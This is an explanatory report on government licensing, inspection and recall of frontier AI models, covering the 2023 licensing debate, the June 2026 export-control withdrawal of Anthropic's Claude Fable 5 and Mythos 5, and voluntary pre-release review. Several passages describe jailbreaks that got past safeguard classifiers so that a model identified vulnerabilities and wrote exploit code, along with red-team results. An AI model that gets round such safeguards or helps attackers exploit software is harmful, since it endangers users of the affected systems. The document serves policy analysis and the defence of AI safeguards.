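# Government licensing and recall of frontier AI models, and the risks of concentrating that power

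## What it means to license, inspect or recall an AI model

Governments license, inspect and recall many products that can injure people on a large scale, among them drugs, aircraft and cars. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether governments should do the same with frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Supporters of government control fear that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that its developer could lose control of it. Opponents point to cost and delay. People on both sides also worry that an official who decides which models may exist could use that power to protect favored companies or punish disfavored ones.

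An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training produces these weights over months on a large cluster of chips. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of what a government can do depends on who holds the file.

### Five powers

Government control over AI models consists of five powers, and a government can hold one without the others. People often use "licensing" to mean all five.

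Licensing a developer means deciding whether a company may develop frontier models. The government assesses how well the company protects its models from theft, how it manages risk and whether it reports accidents. A framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in 2023 took roughly this form. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an oversight body, and their licenses would depend on maintaining programs for testing, data governance and incident reporting.

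Approving a model is a decision about one product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government permission that depends at least partly on those experiments. Pre-release review is a looser term that covers any testing by a government or an outside party before the public can use a model, even if the tester has no authority to refuse permission.

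Inspection is the power to gather information by demanding documents, visiting sites or requiring audits. It can't stop a company from doing anything by itself, but Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that every other enforcement measure depends on it. For a time, the US government used little else. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring AI companies to provide safety test results under a Korean War statute about defense production, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). The companies had to report the results but still decided for themselves what to release.

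A corrective order leaves the product on the market but requires the developer to fix a named fault, such as a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). A withdrawal order removes the product from the market. A shutdown order is the emergency version of withdrawal, requiring the developer to immediately slow, suspend or stop a running model. "Recall" covers both corrections and removals, so a recalled model may be back in service the same day with a new filter.

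### From training to release

A regulator can begin to exercise control before a model exists. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, describes one possible sequence. The company first consults the regulator about whether its project is at the frontier. If it is, the regulator must approve a plan for safe and secure training before training starts. While the model trains, the regulator draws up the requirements for release and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets them. If the regulator then approves the model, the company may deploy it in a specified setting, and the regulator stays involved for as long as the model is in use.

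Before releasing a new model, a company uses it internally and tries it out on a small scale, a stage that outsiders rarely see. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as a reason to consider licensing development as well as release. Someone could steal a model before it goes on sale, and some models may never go on sale because the developer uses them to create intellectual property and sells that instead. Government powers that begin at release would not cover either case. Anderljung and colleagues found some precedents for licensing development, though these are less common than ordinary product licensing. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate for testing, and most holders of certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess security risks and submit to inspection.

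Approval at release cannot be final, because a model that passed its tests can still turn out to be dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. The testers may have missed something, since no test covers every use that the public will find. Or the model may become more capable after the tests, when users connect it to other software or run it in a loop as an agent. Such improvements can arrive much faster than a new model, which takes months to build. Corrective orders and withdrawal let a regulator act when a released model turns out to be dangerous.

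### What a recall can reach

The easiest case is a hosted model, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. The developer can change or stop the model for every customer, within hours if necessary. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it.

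Switching a model off is also only one of the options. O'Brien and colleagues list several milder ones:

- banning particular users, or keeping access open only for a trusted list
- capping how many requests the model will answer in a given time
- filtering its outputs, or stopping customers from training it further
- forbidding high-stakes uses, or cutting the model off from outside tools

Even a shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent reviewer agrees. An authority that can only order a total shutdown has to choose between doing that and doing nothing.

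A model is harder to recall when others hold copies of it. A developer may have given the weights to a partner, such as a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers. The developer may not be able to shut off that copy itself, so the partner has to act as well. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with partners who have access to the weights, and to get partners and computing providers to adopt the same emergency procedures in advance.

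Open weights, meaning model files published for anyone to download and run, cannot be recalled. O'Brien and colleagues call their own toolkit "largely unenforceable" for such models. A government can order the developer to take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, so any control it wants over the model itself has to come before publication. Even when a hosted model is withdrawn, the means of reproducing it can remain public. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in March 2023 by training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from a larger OpenAI model. The training cost less than $600, though Alpaca fell well short of the model it imitated. The researchers soon took Alpaca offline over cost and safety, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed public.

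The two kinds of model also affect each other. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company's weights leak, and strangers use the leaked model to devise jailbreaks against another company's stronger hosted model. The second company cannot block the jailbreaks fast enough and shuts its model down, but the leaked model remains in circulation.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every gatekeeper sometimes approves a dangerous product and sometimes refuses or delays a safe one. With tests of a given quality, being stricter reduces dangerous approvals but increases needless refusals. Only better tests reduce both. This trade-off is best quantified in drug regulation, where there are data.

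Approving a harmful product and delaying a safe one draw different political pressure because different people notice them. When an approved product hurts someone, there is a victim, a date and an official who signed the approval. When a safe product arrives late or never, most of the people who would have gained from it do not know what they missed. An agency that fears blame therefore has a reason to be slow. Pressure to move faster comes mainly from companies, which know what a delay costs them, and from politicians worried about foreign rivals. For example, in Senate testimony in May 2025, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that new models and features reached the European Union late because of the long process there. He predicted that OpenAI would be unable to offer some "quite safe and robust" services under such rules. He may well be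 right, but he has a stake in the products he was describing, and he put no figure on the harm to users.

After release, the pressures on an authority seem likely to reverse. Once hospitals or energy companies have built a model into their work, withdrawing it harms identifiable customers, who will complain at once, while the danger this would avert may still be hypothetical. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow and to make developers, and possibly regulators, more reluctant to withdraw a model. An authority could therefore be too cautious about approving models and too timid about recalling them, because in both cases it would be avoiding the more visible harm.

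Both errors are hard to count for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits these models badly, partly because of "Knightian uncertainty", a risk to which nobody can attach a sensible probability. Another reason is that the regulated product is hard to define. If a developer adds a tool or loosens a filter, it is not obvious whether the old approval still holds.

### The licensing debate of 2023

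The idea of an AI license reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for a monitoring agency with authority to "call things back." Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and build on existing agencies, though under questioning she allowed that some tools might need a license. Altman said his scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do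 most of what people can, and not for the models of 2023.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency, and Brookings noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman. Inside Global Tech reported that on September 8, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the framework with the registration scheme described above. The framework included a few checks on the oversight body. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce.

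Anderljung and colleagues, writing in July, were more guarded. The group of 24, which included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treated licensing as one option alongside voluntary certification and penalties from a supervisory authority. They would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They also conceded that a regulator without enough expertise risks regulatory capture, in which its decisions come to favor the firms it regulates, and that even an expert regulator can strengthen the leading companies.

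*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that licensing would be hard to enforce. Malicious actors will not apply for a license, so the government would have to watch data centers for large training runs, and those runs keep getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard cost 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. Falcon, then one of the best open models, took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At the cloud prices the paper quotes, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but the paper estimates less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. It concludes that licensing would gain the government a few years at most, while leaving a handful of companies in charge of the market and exposing thousands of applications to the flaws of the same few models.

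Their two complaints are in tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce will not do much to shut out competitors. The likely bad outcome is a rule that restricts law-abiding small firms and misses everyone else. The cost argument is also strongest for a fixed level of capability. A threshold that rises with the frontier would continue to cover only a few expensive projects, but dangerous older models would fall outside it. The value of a few years' delay depends on what people do with the time. They could, for example, get DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous genes, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend.

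Jeremy Howard, who gave feedback on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, objected on different grounds. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But people inside the company would still have the full model, and if AI becomes very powerful, they will too. A licensing board that decides who may join them would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world." Howard would rather regulate uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many people can work on defenses.

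Howard and the licensing camp mainly disagree about whether a model can do harm before it is released. Howard says it can't, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is true, but the developer's own staff or a thief can use an unreleased model, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to cover development too. Howard's remedy also has a drawback, since nobody can correct or withdraw a model's weights once they are public. He accepts this because he believes defenders with full access will outnumber and outdo attackers.

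Some proposals fell between these camps. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI "super-regulator" would conflict with the many agencies that already oversee some use of AI. It favored mandatory incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a large new staff.

### Power without a license

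Congress had not passed a licensing law by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues asked whether the government could build a full oversight regime from its existing powers. They concluded that it could not, but they listed many partial substitutes, including emergency economic sanctions, conditions on federal contracts, and export controls, which already require a license to send some software abroad. They also listed a 1934 statute that may let the government seize or shut down computers in a national emergency, though they thought it unlikely to be used. Many of these powers belong to the president or to departments that answer to the president.

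Altman changed his position. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous." Fortune (2025) called that testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He wanted industry to work out the standards and was content for a government body to adopt them afterwards, so he was not endorsing pure self-regulation. By June 2026 he was urging Congress to reject pre-release approvals and pay for testing at the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

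Within weeks his company faced something close to what he had opposed. Early that month OpenAI agreed to comply with an executive order from President Donald Trump that set up voluntary review, as *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported. *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis* (Hess, 2026) then described a plan to give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers, after government approval, and an industry worried that the voluntary system was not so voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI said it was restricting the release at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were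 also withdrawn that month.

Participants in the 2023 debate mostly pictured an agency created by statute, with published standards. By the summer of 2026, the United States had something closer to a series of requests from the White House. Either arrangement can produce concentrated authority, in which one body or person sets the standard, judges compliance and orders withdrawal, with little outside check. An agency can gain this authority if Congress gives it all five powers and no rival. A president can gain it without Congress, through emergency and national security powers and through requests that companies dare not refuse. An industry body can gain it if the government adopts the rules that the largest developers write for themselves. If licenses are scarce, or if nobody regulates, a few firms may hold the authority in practice because they have the model weights.

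## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, nobody could use them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Congress had passed no law on recalling AI models, so the department used export law.

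### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Much of the public record of this episode comes from Anthropic, which is an interested party, or from people close to it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, for defending software. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

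Officials already distrusted the way Anthropic chose its partners. The company had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 American firms in the spring, and the administration then approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company once the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

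The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

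Accounts of June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. Digital Today, a Korean news site, describes three calls with about six senior officials. On these calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was limited and not a serious threat, and Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision."

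The hours of argument and the 90-minute deadline could both be real. But if Amodei was already disputing the bypass on those calls, Anthropic knew at least roughly what had alarmed the government before the formal order arrived.

The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. One source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic itself says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials replied that Anthropic had failed to honor the June 2 executive order on voluntary review.

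### How an order about foreigners became a recall

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides what American companies need a license to send abroad. It usually does this through public rules and lists, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. BIS used the same tool with Anthropic, but that letter covered foreigners everywhere.

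Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on two provisions. One lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" before it could transfer either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording and adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

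The phrase about foreign persons extended the order to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a California company gives a controlled blueprint to a visiting engineer from India, for example, the law may treat this as an export to India. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents but covers other foreign staff, so Anthropic's foreign employees also lost permission to use the models.

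In principle, American citizens could have kept using Fable. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, especially for people using the models through a business customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee might reach a model indirectly, through an employer's coding tool or an automated agent. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

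Another firm, HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A future order of this kind might therefore affect only foreign nationals, but the company would have to check every user's identity documents.

### The dispute over legality

Export law has long covered intangible things such as source code. What is disputed is whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received anything that the law controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face and considered three things that the government might be controlling:

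- **The weights.** These fit best, since they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so this control would reach only some of Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answers about cyberattack tools might qualify. Whether this justifies a total ban depends on how well Anthropic's filters work.
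- **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

Bloomberg published the letter the day after Rozenshtein wrote. The letter named the models, not a category of output, which makes the second theory harder to use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then argued against the third theory. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user similarly sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code.

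The government would probably answer that users can copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as was done with Alpaca. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Distillation is a real concern, and Anthropic itself has complained about foreign labs doing it, but a jailbreak, not distillation, alarmed officials in June. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick relied on a provision about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, for an order that covered every foreign national.

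Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of the government's existing powers, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." The letter also raised a free-speech question, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Critics in Congress focused on procedure. On June 18 a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies, what evidence it had, what would make it lift the order, and who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that none was required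 (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter.

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers sued the government. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that builds AI tools for lawyers, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so the court never ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, later said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI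 "without warning, without evidence, and without process," as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about how dangerous this was.

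Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight included the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of anything shown in the report. Anthropic also says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a safety margin.

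Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Freifeld of Reuters.

Digital Today reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested. It also cited Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for short exchanges within hours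 and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. That can be true even if experts could breach the safeguards without much difficulty.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence against the charge that these particular outputs were dangerous, but it does less to rule out that the same technique might extract something worse, because the model behind Fable's safeguards was much more capable than the eight others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. An independent test on harder targets would have been the best way to find out whether the technique could extract something worse.

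The eventual fix was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If this summary is fair, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but Kessler told Congress that the department assessed such risks at CAISI, so CAISI's opinion should have mattered a good deal.

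### The government's reasons

In the letter, Freifeld reports, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Lutnick did not explain what had created that risk. In July, Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarizes Sacks's fuller account, in which the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps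 within a few weeks.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" and that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A White House official said, "our hands were tied." An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us," and added that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance.

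Each of these reasons implies a different condition for bringing the models back. Anthropic needed a better filter if the worry was the jailbreak, but nothing it did would help if the worry was the state of government networks. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, no test could show that it had improved, although one source suggested that an attitude fix might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

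The order applied only to Anthropic. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration. That is a coherent rule about capability, but it was not published. Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but officials denied that the order was retaliatory.

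### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost Fable for almost three weeks. Anthropic's older models remained available, so most people could switch to Opus 4.8, and few businesses are likely to have become deeply dependent on Fable, which had been on sale for only three days. Legion, however, said that every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. HSF Kramer notes that Legion also had employees in Canada.

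Switching to another model also took effort. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call one of the two models, work out which foreign employees could access it, and check their contracts and validation rules before moving the work.

The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because the order took it away from defenders who were using it to repair their own organizations' software. Officials said at the time that they needed a few weeks to harden the government's systems. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, argued that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. There are no public figures for any of these losses.

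Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus listed the June restrictions among the risks to investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company warned that similar actions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how they ended.

### The terms of return

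The government restored access to the models in two stages. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place and notes that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

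On June 30, a second letter ended the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic continued to work with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners.

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. When the controls ended, Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this extends cooperation that began almost two years earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the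 government gained by switching the models off.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." But it objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow potential jailbreak, and warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. This warning is somewhat persuasive because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

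A correction to one safeguard ended the dispute. A power to order corrections, with a deadline and a right to see the evidence, might have led to the same classifier while leaving Fable on the market. The government could still have withdrawn the model if Anthropic had refused, or if tests had shown that the danger was too great to wait for a correction.

### Scoring a jailbreak

If every model can be jailbroken, a government needs some way to tell a minor jailbreak from one that justifies a shutdown. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

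- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In the more detailed draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return, reviewers may raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Amazon's finding would probably have received a 0 if Anthropic is right that eight other models could do the same thing.

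The scale measures gain over the tools available at the time, so the score for the same behavior can fall. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A lower score makes sense when defenders have caught up, but it makes less sense if the only change is that several companies have released equally risky models, since attackers would then have more ways to do the same damage.

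CNAS proposed its own four criteria. Like Anthropic, it would ask how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could obtain it. It would also ask whether the jailbreak holds up over a long conversation or an extended automated task. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the assessment. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries it on other companies' models and matches the response to the risk, from a patch up to cutting off public access. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. A score from Anthropic would probably not have settled the argument in June, because the government disputed the facts Anthropic would have used to calculate it.

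## Voluntary pre-release review in the United States

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press. The White House called off a signing in May, and Trump said he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. He signed a milder version on June 2. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final order gave the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

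### What the order set up

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model." If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

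The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, and the order sets no limit on the early-access period.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered model, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so developers have to ask whether a model is covered. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

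Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This clause doesn't prohibit the government from requiring a license under another law, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The action against Anthropic was therefore compatible with the wording of the order, whether or not it was lawful under export law. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

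The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The report also says that storing sensitive details of many companies' models on federal systems would make those systems a target.

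### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework was finished. The company had been showing the model to officials since before Anthropic withdrew Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 24, Altman discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model to only a few partners at first. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

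OpenAI had planned an open launch. On June 26 it instead gave the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ slightly on how much influence the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reports that the government approved it. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. It is unclear whether officials rejected any companies.

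In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which kept it below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It gave the remaining uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases, so the government's request was not the only reason on record. But Altman introduced the limited preview as "bad news," and the company wrote that this kind of access process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from cyber defenders, among others.

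CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. The model went on general sale on July 9, after a 13-day preview. The Axios report mentions testing and meetings but no test results or required changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the preview period made anyone safer.

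### A rulebook that only participants can read

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials briefed companies on August 4, and three sources told Axios that day that the administration had no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

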